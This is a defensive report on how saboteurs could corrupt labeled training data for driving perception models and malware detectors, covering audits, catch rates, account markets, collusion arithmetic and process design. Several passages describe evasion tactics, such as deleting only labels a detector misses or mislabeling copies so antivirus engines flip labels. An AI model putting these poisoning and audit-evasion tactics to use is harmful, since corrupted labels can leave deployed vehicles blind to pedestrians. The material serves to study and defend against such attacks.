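Dey and Islam acknowledge that their experiments cover only one dataset of tiny images, one type of network, one working trigger and one share of false labels. DINOv2 was trained on web images that resemble CIFAR-10, and it may do worse on unfamiliar images. Their attacker chose which labels to falsify but couldn't adapt the rest of the attack to the audit, so a stronger attacker might do better. They tested deletion but not relabeling. The figures for catching 90% of false labels also depend on knowledge a real defender lacks. With a fixed cutoff that a defender could set, the neighbor test caught 91% of the false labels in the truck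 attack and 68% in the dog attack.

For driving data, a requester could crop each labeled box and audit the crops as separate images. The audit would miss a cyclist whose box an annotator deleted, because there would be no crop to check.

### Checks across frames and sensors

Driving data provides other evidence about a missing object, because the same cyclist usually appears in many frames and often in both the camera image and the lidar scan. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) turns this into simple rules. One flags an object that vanishes and soon comes back, and another flags camera and lidar boxes that don't match. When a rule flagged a model's output, the model was wrong in 88–100% of the cases checked by hand, but these figures don't cover labels drawn by people. The first rule also requires frames that are close together, and the nuScenes driving dataset,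 at two frames a second, was too sparse for it.

The first rule would flag a saboteur who deletes a cyclist's label from one frame, but not one who deletes it from the whole clip. Catching the second kind of deletion requires a detector that looks for objects independently of the human labels.

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, describe a system of this kind, called Fixy. It runs a lidar detector on the scene, links the predicted boxes into tracks and keeps the tracks for which no human drew a box. It then ranks those tracks by how plausible their sizes and speeds are, based on existing labels. In one example, a truck's two predicted boxes have volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 m³, with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and its speed of 2 m/s has a likelihood of 0.21. The track's score is the average of the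 logarithms:

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

A flickering false detection, whose size jumps from frame to frame, would score lower. The highest-scoring tracks go to an expert first.

The detector and the size statistics both depend on earlier labels, so long-running sabotage could corrupt them too. If an annotator had always drawn cyclists too small, small cyclists would look normal. Kang and colleagues got better results with a detector trained on labels that experts had audited.

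Lidar could also expose shrunken boxes, because it measures distance without using anyone's label. If the scan puts a car 20 m away but the height of its box implies 25 m, the box is probably too short. A single pedestrian is harder to judge, because a box 10% too short makes a 1.75 m person appear 1.58 m tall, which is an ordinary height. But the difference should show in an average over hundreds of one annotator's boxes. None of the work described here tested this check against dishonest annotators.

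### Measured catch rates on driving data

To measure what share of labeling errors an audit catches, someone must first find them all. Kang and colleagues did this for one 15-second scene and found 24 objects that the vendor's annotators had never labeled. Their error-ranking tool, Fixy, placed 18 of them (75%) among its ten highest-ranked suggestions for each class. It also flagged a motorcycle that was visible near the car for less than a second and that an internal audit had missed. In the public Lyft driving dataset, 32 of 46 scenes contained errors, although a leading vendor had labeled them. There, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32–39% for hand-written rules.

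Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023), in *LMD*, also compared a lidar detector with human boxes. They added a second model that estimates whether each detection is correct, then looked at detections that this model rated as likely correct but that matched no human box. On nuScenes, 43 of the top 100 pointed to real annotation errors. This count doesn't measure how many errors the method missed.

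The largest comparison is *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). Crowd workers searched four well-known datasets again for missed objects, and at least 11 people voted on each object's class. The researchers then tested how many of the original errors automatic methods could find. The table covers the two driving datasets. Each method used the cutoff that best balanced the share of errors caught against the share of flags that were correct.

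| Method | KITTI: errors caught | KITTI: flags that were right | Cityscapes: errors caught | Cityscapes: flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank unmatched detections by the detector's confidence | 62% | 57% | 44% | 28% |
| ObjectLab | 34% | 41% | 39% | 24% |
| Loss inspection | 25% | 21% | 41% | 19% |
| MetaDetect | 16% | 51% | 34% | 24% |

The simplest method did best on both. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) uses a trained detector to score images for missing, badly placed or misclassified boxes. Loss inspection flags labels that poorly match a detector's predictions. MetaDetect, which works on camera images, is the predecessor of Riedlinger and colleagues' method.

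Earlier tests made these methods look better, partly because they used simulated errors. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) simulated errors for its benchmark and checked only 200 suggestions by hand on each real dataset. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a label-error detector on simulated errors. It reports better results than earlier methods on simulated and real errors, but Penquitt and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

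Catching more errors means checking many more flags. On KITTI, reviewing every detection without a matching label would catch almost all the errors, but fewer than one in 50 of those flags would point to a real error.

These catch rates are for honest errors, and sabotage could be easier or harder to find. KITTI had 30,903 errors by the broad definition used in the test but only 3,614 by a stricter one that leaves out small and ambiguous objects. Many of the rest involved objects that were tiny, hidden, or in areas the original annotators had marked as not fully labeled. A pretrained detector would probably detect a nearby cyclist more easily than a distant car, so deleting the cyclist's label would be risky for a saboteur. But a saboteur who can run the same detector could delete the labels of only the cyclists it misses.

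A smaller study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of this risk. It counted 330 pedestrians in KITTI who were at least 25 pixels tall and whose labels were missing or badly misplaced. One detector found at most 186 of them and another at most 260, so no ranking of either detector's boxes could recover the other 21–44%. When smaller pedestrians were included, the detectors missed up to 66%.

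Correcting the labels also takes care. When Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people only whether each box showed a pedestrian, the answers introduced several hundred new errors, more than they removed. A requester who suspects collusion would also want to send these questions to a different workforce, since the same colluders could otherwise vote again.

### From false labels to the people behind them

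An audit's flags are more useful when the requester counts them by annotator. Suppose an audit wrongly flags 2% of correct labels. An honest annotator with 1,000 labels would collect about 20 flags, give or take four or five. If a saboteur falsifies 40 of 1,000 labels and the audit catches half of the false ones, the saboteur would collect about 39, which an honest annotator would rarely reach by chance. A total that high justifies having an expert check the annotator's work, even though no single flag proves that a label is false.

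This method examines each annotator separately, but colluders also leave evidence in the mistakes they share. Suppose two annotators each choose the correct one of ten classes 90% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other nine.

| On one image, both give | If they work independently | If one copies the other | How much more likely under copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The correct label | 81% | 90% | 1.1 times |
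| The same false label | 0.11% | 10% | 90 times |

Honest annotators often agree on correct labels, so shared correct answers are almost no evidence of copying. One shared false label is as strong a sign as about 43 shared correct ones. It is weaker evidence on a yes/no question, where the same false answer is only 10 times more likely under copying, and weaker still if the mistake is common. For example, honest annotators who misread an instruction and box only the bicycle will share hundreds of false boxes. A requester should therefore give the most weight to shared errors that few other people make.

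KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, looked for workers who share answers without meaning to sabotage the results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, grouped accounts with similar answers and used a small number of gold questions to decide which groups were fake. Testing accounts as a group requires far fewer gold questions per account. In an earlier example, telling a careful saboteur from an honest annotator took about 300 gold questions. If the saboteur runs ten accounts and each answers different gold questions, 30 per account would give the same evidence.

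Random assignment makes colluding groups hard to find, because few pairs of annotators share enough images. Colluders who choose their own items are easier to find. If two accounts each label 300 out of 100,000 images, they would share about one by chance, so an overlap of 40 is suspicious even before anyone looks at their answers. But ten colluders can form 45 pairs, so they could corrupt 40 images while adding at most one image to any pair's overlap.

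A confirmed false label may be the best starting point for finding a group that careful. Once an expert finds a cyclist whose consensus label is "pedestrian", the requester can look up which accounts voted for it and have the expert check other images where those accounts agreed with each other and an honest annotator disagreed. Each false label confirmed this way may lead to another member of the group.

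### Undoing the damage

A requester can trace a corrupted label to an annotator only if each annotator's original answer was stored with the account that gave it, because the consensus label doesn't show who voted for it. The requester needs a record of reviewers' changes for the same reason.

Good records also make repairs much cheaper. In the earlier example, 4,000 items had three labels each, colluders supplied a quarter of the labels, and the platform assigned items at random. If the requester removes all the colluders' labels, about 84% of the items still have two or three honest ones. The requester can recount those votes and buy new labels for the 625 items left with one label or none, plus any items whose two remaining labels differ. If the dataset holds only consensus labels, knowing who the colluders were doesn't help, and the safe choice is to relabel all 4,000 items.

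If each item has only one annotator, removing an account's labels leaves no other labels for those items. The requester would then have to relabel all of them, including the ones the account labeled honestly.

Customers who buy finished labels often depend on the vendor for these records. That is enough if an honest vendor has a dishonest annotator, but a dishonest vendor could withhold or invent the records. Cleaning the dataset doesn't repair a model already trained on it. The customer has to retrain the model, and therefore needs to know which version of the labels each model was trained on.

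## Who could place coordinated annotators in a workforce, and has it happened?

Someone with a few thousand dollars could probably get dozens of accounts into an open labeling workforce. People already trade and share such accounts to earn better wages, and others have filled labeling projects with junk to collect the pay. Pranksters and annoyed residents have given false answers to other crowd-sourced systems. But none of the incidents described here is confirmed sabotage of perception labels.

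### Accounts for sale

Scale AI recruits annotators through Outlier, a platform that pays different rates in different countries, so a worker in Kenya can earn more on an account registered in Spain. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market based on this difference, in which some people sell accounts and others keep theirs, let someone abroad do the work and split the pay.

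The reporters posed as buyers and as account owners. One man offered them an Indian account for $25. Another asked $70 for an account that he said paid $35 an hour, then raised the price twice, to $150. They paid $100 and never got the account. They also advertised an account for rent, promising the worker 40% of the earnings. One man replied that an owner in Canada was already giving him 50%. The reporters held their fellowships in 2024 and 2025, so prices may have changed since.

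One messaging group they joined had about 1,000 members. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, about 40 of which were removed for breaking the site's rules.

These workers mostly lie about who and where they are, and they have good reason to label honestly because, as one told the reporters, poor work gets accounts suspended. Still, a saboteur could use the same arrangement. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If his claim is true, he already had many accounts and several people who followed his instructions. In a workforce of 1,000 equally busy annotators, 40 accounts would supply 4% of the votes. If each item's label were set by a majority of three votes, someone controlling those accounts could decide the labels of about 0.5% of items under random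 assignment, and up to 6% if the accounts' users could choose their items.

Most of the work the reporters heard about was training chatbots in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry. The work on Outlier's sister platform, Remotasks, is more closely related to driving. According to Gold, its workers help machines interpret data such as lidar from cars.

### What identity checks cost an attacker

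Outlier asks new workers for a name, an address, a local phone number, tax details and photo identification. An attacker can use a recruit's real details instead of forging them. In one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a man with a Kenyan phone number recruited a reporter posing as a Spanish resident and began to open an account in the supposed resident's name. He hid his location with a residential proxy, which makes a connection seem to come from an ordinary home. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for the identity document, so the test doesn't show whether the account would have passed Outlier's checks.

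An identity check at sign-up confirms that the account holder exists, but not who does the work afterwards. It still slows an attacker, who must find a willing person for each account instead of inventing email addresses.

The price of buying accounts is a smaller obstacle. In an earlier example, 59 colluders among 1,000 annotators could corrupt 1% of items when each item gets three votes. At $25 to $150 per account, 59 accounts would cost between about $1,500 and $8,900. The cost could be higher, because some sellers never deliver and the platform would block some accounts early. But the accounts earn money, since the labeling firm pays for false labels along with correct ones. An account that really paid $35 an hour would earn back $150 in less than five hours.

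Keeping the accounts open is probably harder than buying them. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it monitors workers' behavior and deactivates suspicious accounts, and a student who works for the platform in Germany said that it had begun to ban many more people. Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, describes a larger purge. After TikTok creators posted instructions for getting around the location checks, many new accounts appeared, and Outlier demanded government identification and froze thousands of accounts, including those of experienced annotators. This is an opinion column, so the number may be unreliable. If the story is right, the scheme was exposed by publicity, which a saboteur would avoid.

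Repeating identity checks during the work would make it harder to rent out an account, but it also burdens honest workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 challenging Outlier's biometric checks and tracking. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

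Blocking whole countries is cheaper but much cruder. Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Kenyan annotators told AFP they lost access without getting the pay they were owed, while the parent company said it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. The shutdown was supposed to reduce the trade in accounts but may have increased it. AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many of the people looking for accounts are Kenyan because Remotasks once employed so many there. Workers who believe a firm cheated them also have a motive for revenge, although none of these reports describes anyone acting on it.

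### Spam for pay

The largest documented case of bad work involved text. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 Inc. magazine report based on internal Scale AI documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors on a project to train Google's AI systems submitted gibberish, wrong information and chatbot-written reasoning. The project was supposed to employ experts, but a former manager said that nobody checked their degrees. The manager also recalled that the department assigning work once "dumped 800 spammers" into one team. Some of the spammers Scale AI caught got back in by disguising their location.

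It is unclear how much of this reached Google. Former contractors said spammers often got paid, while Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before it reached customers. Both accounts could be true, because a firm can pay for an answer and still discard it before delivery.

The spammers wanted money for little effort, and apparently each acted alone, which makes them less dangerous to a majority vote than colluders. Chatbots weaken this distinction, because annotators who use the same one can make the same errors without knowing of one another. When three independent annotators each err on 10% of yes/no questions, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of them. If all three paste the questions into the same chatbot, which also errs on 10% of them and gives each annotator the same answer, the majority is wrong on 10%.

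Supervisors on the Google project were advised to run answers through ZeroGPT, a program meant to recognize text from ChatGPT. Such programs look for patterns in prose, so copied answers would be harder to recognize in perception work, where an answer may be the single word "cyclist" or the four coordinates of a box.

In May 2026, Kled, a company that pays people to upload photographs and other data, blocked all of Nigeria, according to Legit.ng's *US Data Firm Blacklists Nigeria* (2026). Its founder said that about 95% of the activity there was fraudulent, with users uploading black screens, duplicates and AI-generated images. The company had paid out hundreds of thousands of dollars within four months. The fraud rate is the founder's own figure, and the users faked images rather than labels. But the case shows that a company can pay for worthless visual data for months before it reacts,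 even when much of the data is as crude as a black screen.

### False words and false traffic jams

Other people have supplied false answers for reasons unrelated to wages. In 2009, a loose online group called Anonymous used automated votes to rig a Time magazine poll. Time stopped the programs by adding reCAPTCHA, which asks visitors to type two distorted words. Its inventors, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, explain in *reCAPTCHA* that one word has a known answer and works like a gold question. The other is a word in a scanned book that software couldn't identify. If a visitor gets the known word right, their answer for the other word counts as a vote on what it is.

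Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes how the group tried to exploit this. Its members planned to type the known word correctly and the same obscene word for every unknown one. If enough unknown words entered the pool of known words with that false answer, their voting programs could pass the test again. A core of about a dozen people, with some outside help, entered roughly 200,000 tests by hand, and some spent more than 40 hours doing so.

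The inventors had considered this kind of poisoning in their 2008 paper and called it infeasible, because a program guessing at random would get three known words right only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. That argument doesn't apply to people, who can read the known words. The system's size protected it in 2009. reCAPTCHA served over 400 million tests a week and sent each unknown word to several random visitors. Even if all 200,000 entries had fallen within one week and contained the false word, they would have been 0.05% of the answers. A false word that the scanning software hadn't guessed needed three human votes to be accepted. The chance of the first three answers to a word all coming from the group would have been about one in 8 billion. At the 2008 rate of 4 million words a day, that would happen about once every five and a half years.

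Von Ahn said that the group would have needed at least 100 times as many entries to succeed. This is roughly consistent with the arithmetic, since supplying 5% of the answers would raise the group's chance of getting a false word through to one in 8,000, or about 500 words a day. The claim that no false words got through comes from the reCAPTCHA team itself. The team also mentioned a filter for people who keep typing offensive words, but a saboteur could have avoided it by choosing an ordinary word. A small vendor team lacks the protection that reCAPTCHA got from its large number of contributors.

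False reports in the navigation app Waze were closer to a protest. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes a Maryland resident who reported imaginary wrecks and speed traps on his street every rush hour to keep drivers away. Waze removed him within two weeks, and he said his reports hadn't done much. In the Los Angeles area, neighbors filed the same false report from several accounts to make it more believable. A Waze spokeswoman said false accident reports don't last, because the next ten drivers will report that nothing is there.

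That correction depends on honest users continuing to arrive. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker controls most of the apparent traffic. They ran 15 simulated Waze drivers on a closed campus to avoid disturbing real motorists. Waze didn't verify email addresses, so software could open the accounts. Parking the simulated cars on the road had no effect, and neither did driving them slowly, since slow traffic was normal there. The researchers then created a false history of fast traffic by having the cars drive at 70 km/h for 20 minutes before slowing down. Waze showed a jam that lasted about 20 minutes after the cars had stopped, and it sent drivers along a different route.

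Waze's main protection against false reports is that other drivers can check them, and thousands may pass a reported accident in a day. Driving labels lack this protection because, after delivery, perhaps nobody will look at a particular frame again.

### Bribes, reviewers and subcontractors

Instead of opening accounts, an attacker could hire annotators through websites that connect paying customers with people willing to carry out malicious campaigns. *Man vs. Machine* (2014) studies such websites and uses data on their workers from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Because the workers are real people, they can get past tests meant to stop software. The study didn't look at labeling.

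Bribing existing annotators would probably be cheap. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, puts the average pay for data work in Brazil at under $2 an hour, so a full month's wages would be less than about $350. Keeping the bribes secret would be harder. If an attacker approached 59 annotators and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%, compared with 5% for a single reviewer. Bribery is therefore better suited to an attacker who needs only one person with the power to change labels after the vote. An attacker who needs many votes would do better to buy accounts.

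A vendor or subcontractor can assign the work, appoint the reviewers and keep the records. Buyers have trouble seeing that far down the supply chain. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* reports that SOMO, a Dutch research group, counted almost 500 companies in data collection and labeling. Five large technology firms alone use at least 30 intermediaries. Renting out accounts adds another layer that neither the buyer nor the vendor has approved.

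The secrecy also hinders some attackers. According to Dias, job postings often leave out the final client and identify projects only by nicknames. An annotator with a grudge against a particular carmaker may not know whose images they are labeling, though a subcontractor's managers are more likely to know.

Someone could also corrupt the instructions that honest annotators follow. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Scale AI kept confidential project files in openly accessible online documents, some of which outsiders could edit. If one of those editable files told annotators how to draw boxes around cyclists, an intruder could change "bicycle and rider" to "bicycle only". Honest annotators would then all make the same error, and their agreement would make the labels look reliable.

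### Fooling an automatic labeler

When software assigns the labels, an attacker can change an item so that the software mislabels it. Yang, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a September 2026 study of malware detectors. Developers often train these detectors on files that antivirus programs have labeled. Many developers rely on VirusTotal, a service that runs each uploaded file through more than 70 antivirus engines. A common rule counts a file as malicious if about ten or more engines flag it.

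Antivirus engines often react to short, specific patterns in a file, while the detectors trained on their labels look at much broader features. The researchers made small changes that affected the engines but hardly altered what a detector would learn from. They tested 30 harmless files and 30 malicious ones on VirusTotal:

| Files | Average alarms before the change | Average alarms after it | Label under the ten-alarm rule |
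| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 0 | 25.9 | Changes to "malicious" |
| Malicious | 52.4 | 29.4 | Stays "malicious" |

The attack caused the real service to mislabel harmless files, but it didn't disguise malware well enough to pass as harmless. These results are averages, so individual files could be exceptions.

To test how such labels affect a trained model, Yang and colleagues built a smaller labeling service from 13 engines and trained eight kinds of detector on its output. They added up to 100 altered copies of each target file to the training data. On average, the detectors misjudged the unaltered targets 92% of the time with 100 copies and 56% of the time with five. Their scores on other files barely changed. Each target's copies made up 0.06% of the training data, but the copies of all 60 targets together made up 3.7%. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the developers would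 collect the altered files, which an attacker can't guarantee.

The 26 engines that wrongly raised an alarm resemble colluders in a majority vote, though nobody had to recruit them. Driving datasets might have a similar weakness when a model drafts the labels, since something in the scene could make the model overlook a cyclist. However, a person usually reviews those drafts, whereas the malware experiment had no human review.

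### What silence about sabotage can tell

The incidents involving people differ in motive, but they have something in common in how they became public.

| Incident | Motive | How it became known | Did false data reach the final product? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account trading on Outlier | Pay | Sellers advertised in online groups | Unknown; many workers may have labeled honestly |
| Spam on the Google project | Pay | Former contractors and leaked documents | Scale AI says no |
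| Fake uploads to Kled | Pay | The founder announced it | Unknown |
| reCAPTCHA flood | Rigging a poll | Participants described it to a blogger | The reCAPTCHA team says no |
| False reports on Waze | Diverting traffic | Waze noticed, and a participant spoke to a reporter | Yes, but with little effect |

The people involved advertised, boasted or produced so much bad data that others noticed. A careful saboteur would do none of this. If someone mislabeled 40 night-time cyclists and labeled everything else well, the errors would look like the ordinary mistakes that are common in driving datasets. Researchers who audited such datasets looked for wrong labels and had no reason to ask whether the errors were deliberate. A vendor that discovered sabotage would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

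The lack of reported cases is therefore only strong evidence if a case would probably have become public. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that at least one saboteur has corrupted a driving dataset. If such a case had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2%. If it had only a 5% chance, the estimate should fall only to 19%. The 90% figure might suit a crude attack that ruins thousands of labels, and the 5% figure a careful attack on one rare scene. These sources also aren't a systematic search. Most of the reporters were investigating pay and fraud, and a search of court cases, vendors' incident records or security reports might find cases they missed.

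Weak incentives and practical obstacles are better reasons to think sabotage is rare than the lack of reported cases. Annotators gain nothing from a car that fails years later, and most can't choose which images they label. An outsider who wants to harm a carmaker would have to wait for the company to train a model and put it on the road, without knowing whether the false labels had worked.

These reasons depend on motive, which the right buyer could change quickly. An organizer who runs 40 accounts for wages already has the people and the access. He would need only a buyer who paid more for a few false labels than he stood to lose if the platform closed his accounts.

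## How can a labeling process be built to withstand a given number of colluders?

With 500 annotators and three votes per image, a project can limit the damage from about 29 colluders to 1% of the images they target, but only if annotators can't choose their images and no single reviewer can overwrite a label. If annotators can choose, two accounts are enough to control an image, and a reviewer who can overwrite labels can do it alone.

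The project below is invented. All its figures are arithmetic from the stated assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a real workforce.

### One project from end to end

The dataset has 100,000 images and each gets three votes, so an average annotator labels 600. The attacker wants the consensus label to be "no pedestrian" on 1,000 images that show a pedestrian at dusk. The platform assigns images at random, so each annotator sees about six of the 1,000. For now, suppose honest annotators never make mistakes and colluders always lie on these images.

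After the vote, trusted staff relabel 10% of the dusk images without seeing the existing labels. If the colluders have flipped n labels, the chance that the recheck misses all of them is about 0.9ⁿ.

| Colluders among 500 annotators | Share of votes | Dusk images mislabeled | Chance that the recheck misses every one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 5% | 7 | 48% |
| 50 | 10% | 28 | 5% |
| 100 | 20% | 104 | Nearly zero |

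The third column uses the formula for three votes, 3q² − 2q³. With 100 colluders, about 10% of the dusk images have false labels. When Jha and colleagues relabeled 10% of trucks as deer, their model's accuracy on trucks fell by roughly seven points. The effect may differ for pedestrians at dusk, but a loss of that size would matter in a car. The 7 false labels from 25 colluders would probably do little harm.

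Honest mistakes make the recheck harder to interpret. If honest annotators get 10% of these images wrong, the majority vote is wrong on 28 of the 1,000 even without colluders. A single wrong label in the recheck is then no sign of an attack, so staff have to count the errors. Suppose they investigate whenever seven or more of the 100 rechecked images are mislabeled.

| Colluders | Wrong labels among 1,000 | Errors expected in the recheck | Chance of an investigation |
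| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 28 | 3 | 2% |
| 25 | 57 | 6 | 34% |
| 50 | 95 | 9 | 84% |
| 100 | 191 | 19 | Nearly certain |

So a small group would more often than not escape this check. It would also do more damage than in the first table.

### Chosen images and overwritten labels

If annotators can pick their own images, two accounts can each label all 1,000 dusk images and flip every label. A limit of 1,200 labels per account, twice the average, wouldn't stop them, because they need only 1,000 each.

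The vote no longer restrains a colluding pair, so the recheck is the only defense. It would expose a pair that flipped every label they controlled, since all 100 rechecked labels would be wrong. A careful pair would flip fewer. The recheck has a 53% chance of missing all the false labels if there are six, and a 5% chance if there are 28.

A reviewer who can overwrite labels can corrupt them without any annotator's help. If ten reviewers share the work equally, each handles about 100 dusk images. One dishonest reviewer could change all 100, about as many as 100 colluding annotators could change under random assignment. The blind recheck therefore has to come after the last step at which anyone can change a label.

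Requiring a second reviewer to approve each change stops a lone dishonest reviewer, provided the platform picks the second reviewer at random. If two of the ten reviewers collude, one of them reviews a given image first with probability 2/10, and the other is chosen to approve the change with probability 1/9. They could therefore mislabel about 22 of the 1,000 images.

### What each control buys

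The table shows how many people an attacker needs in order to mislabel about 100 of the dusk images. It leaves out honest mistakes and the recheck. Costs are given as shares of the original 300,000 votes. A label from trusted staff counts as four ordinary votes, as in the earlier comparison of gold sets. For the second reviewer, the table assumes that reviewers change 3% of labels and that approving a change costs as much as one vote.

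| Process | Extra cost | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators choose their images | None | 2 annotators |
| Annotators choose, but each may label at most 12 dusk images | None in votes | 17 annotators |
| Random assignment | None in votes | 98 annotators |
| Random assignment with seven votes on each dusk image | 1.3% | 139 annotators |
| One reviewer can overwrite labels | None | 1 reviewer |
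| A second reviewer must approve changes | 1% | 4 of 10 reviewers |
| Trusted staff relabel every dusk image | 1.3% | Members of the trusted staff |

Random assignment comes first because it raises the number from 2 to 98 without extra votes. However, it prevents the project from sending night scenes to the people who are best at labeling them, and it gives honest annotators less freedom to skip images they find confusing. The second reviewer comes next because one dishonest reviewer makes every control on annotators irrelevant.

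Relabeling all the dusk images costs the same as giving them seven votes, and it works against any number of colluding annotators. Relabeling is therefore better value than extra votes for a rare class. Extra votes are the better choice for the whole dataset, because relabeling all 100,000 images would cost more than the original votes did.

Rechecking 10% of the dusk images costs 0.1%. Rechecking a random 10% of the whole dataset would catch as many false dusk labels but cost 13%. The search for dusk images can't rely on the annotators' labels, so it may return too many images. If it returns 5,000 instead of 1,000, relabeling them costs 6.7%.

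When annotators choose their own images, a cap on labels per account helps only if it applies specifically to the critical class. When images are assigned at random, a general cap helps by stopping a few busy accounts from supplying many of the votes. Ten colluders who each do ten times as much work as an honest annotator would cast 17% of the votes and mislabel about 76 dusk images. If the platform limits everyone to twice the average, the same ten would mislabel four or five. Such a cap is easy to impose, but it slows honest full-time annotators and gives attackers a reason to open more accounts.

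The platform can preserve evidence of collusion at no extra cost by hiding annotators' votes from each other. Fifty colluders who lie on every dusk image they receive cast about 300 false votes, and 243 of them are each outvoted by two honest votes. If colluders could see the other votes first, they could lie only where the lie would win, and the evidence from those 243 disagreements would disappear. Colluders can still tell each other which images they have, but the platform can make that less useful by locking each answer on submission and collecting the three votes at different times.

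The disagreements are useful only if the requester counts them by class. Six lies are only 1% of a colluder's 600 labels and look harmless. But honest annotators outvote a colluder on about five of the six dusk images, and an honest annotator with a 10% error rate would almost never be wrong on that many. Colluders could avoid this by using a shared rule to choose half of the images and lying only on those, but they would then flip only half as many labels.

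Mixing vendors and regions works best against a group that has infiltrated a single vendor or region. Suppose three vendors of equal size each supply one vote per image, and all 50 colluders work for the same vendor. They hold 30% of that vendor's votes but can never cast two of the three votes on an image. If honest annotators make no mistakes, mixing reduces the number of flipped labels from 28 to zero. With a 10% honest error rate, it reduces the number of wrong labels only from 95 to 77, because one colluder and one honest mistake still make a majority.

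Mixing vendors doesn't hinder colluders who are spread evenly over all three. Separate contracts also don't guarantee separate people, since two vendors may use the same subcontractor. Because of these limits and the expense of managing three vendors, mixing ranks below random assignment and trusted checks on this list. It ranks higher if the requester worries about a dishonest vendor, because a vendor that supplies all three votes on each item can flip all 1,000 labels, but can't flip any without help if it supplies only one.

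Colluders can confirm their own false labels if images return to the same workforce for relabeling. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes a common development loop in which engineers flag a deployed model's suspected errors and send the images back to the annotation system for new labels. In this loop, flagged images of a critical class should go to different people.

### Why the test set needs its own labelers

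The measures described so far protect the training labels. A separately labeled test set instead shows whether the finished model has the fault, regardless of who caused it.

A corrupted test set hides the fault because the model's mistakes match the false labels. Suppose a dishonest vendor labels all 200 dusk pedestrians in the test set "no pedestrian", as it did in the training set. A sound model that finds 180 of them matches the labels only on the 20 it misses, so it scores 10%. A faulty model that finds only 20 scores 90%, so an engineer comparing the two scores would choose the faulty model.

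Fifty colluders under random assignment couldn't do this, because they would flip only about six of the 200 test labels. The danger comes from anyone who controls a whole class in both sets, such as a vendor, a reviewer or two accounts that choose their own images.

A trusted test set can be small. Suppose earlier models missed 5% of pedestrians at dusk and the attack raises this to 12%. On 200 correctly labeled images, engineers would expect 10 misses without the attack and 24 with it. If they investigate at 16 or more misses, they raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and catch the fault about 97% of the time. At staff prices, the 200 labels cost 0.3% of the vote budget.

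That makes the test set one of the best uses of money here, but it reveals faults only in the kinds of scenes it contains. It would miss an umbrella backdoor if nobody in it carried an umbrella. It also doesn't identify the false training labels or the people behind them. The test labelers should work from the original specification, because an intruder who edits the annotators' instructions would otherwise corrupt both the training and test labels.

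*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, uses a road-sign detector to show where the separation must be made. The example starts with about 52,000 images of German roads in 43 classes and sets aside 20% of each class for internal tests. The test images come from the same collection as the development data, so if one workforce labeled the whole collection, its false labels are in both sets.

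The final check uses a separate verification dataset, created by people who took no part in development. That would protect against colluders if "people" includes the annotators. But a company could meet this requirement as worded by having a second team of engineers send its images to the same labeling vendor. Some of the verification images are altered copies of existing ones, with fog or shade added, and any false labels on the originals would carry over if the copies keep the original labels.

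### What the standards cover

The standard behind that guide, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles. Its stated scope includes unsafe behavior caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but doesn't list sabotage. The introduction's table of related publications on AI and vehicle safety includes no cybersecurity standards.

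Its data requirements could still cover collusion. According to Hawkins, developers must define a lifecycle for their datasets, analyze how a dataset could fall short, look for root causes, and specify countermeasures. They must also be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. A developer could name "coordinated false votes" as a root cause and random assignment as its countermeasure.

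The published examples from practice treat label errors as accidents. Hawkins attributes them to human error and unclear images, and warns that they become more likely as the labeling team grows and its practices diverge. The remedies are to train the staff and check a random sample of the boxes. A saboteur would pass the training, and a random sample rarely includes boxes from a rare class. The warning about team size also conflicts with the case for voting, in which adding honest workers dilutes a fixed number of colluders.

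*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, written by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, gives examples of tests based on the standard. One test requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated would fail. If all 11,000 were annotated, it would pass even with 1,000 deliberately false labels, because the test doesn't check whether labels are correct.

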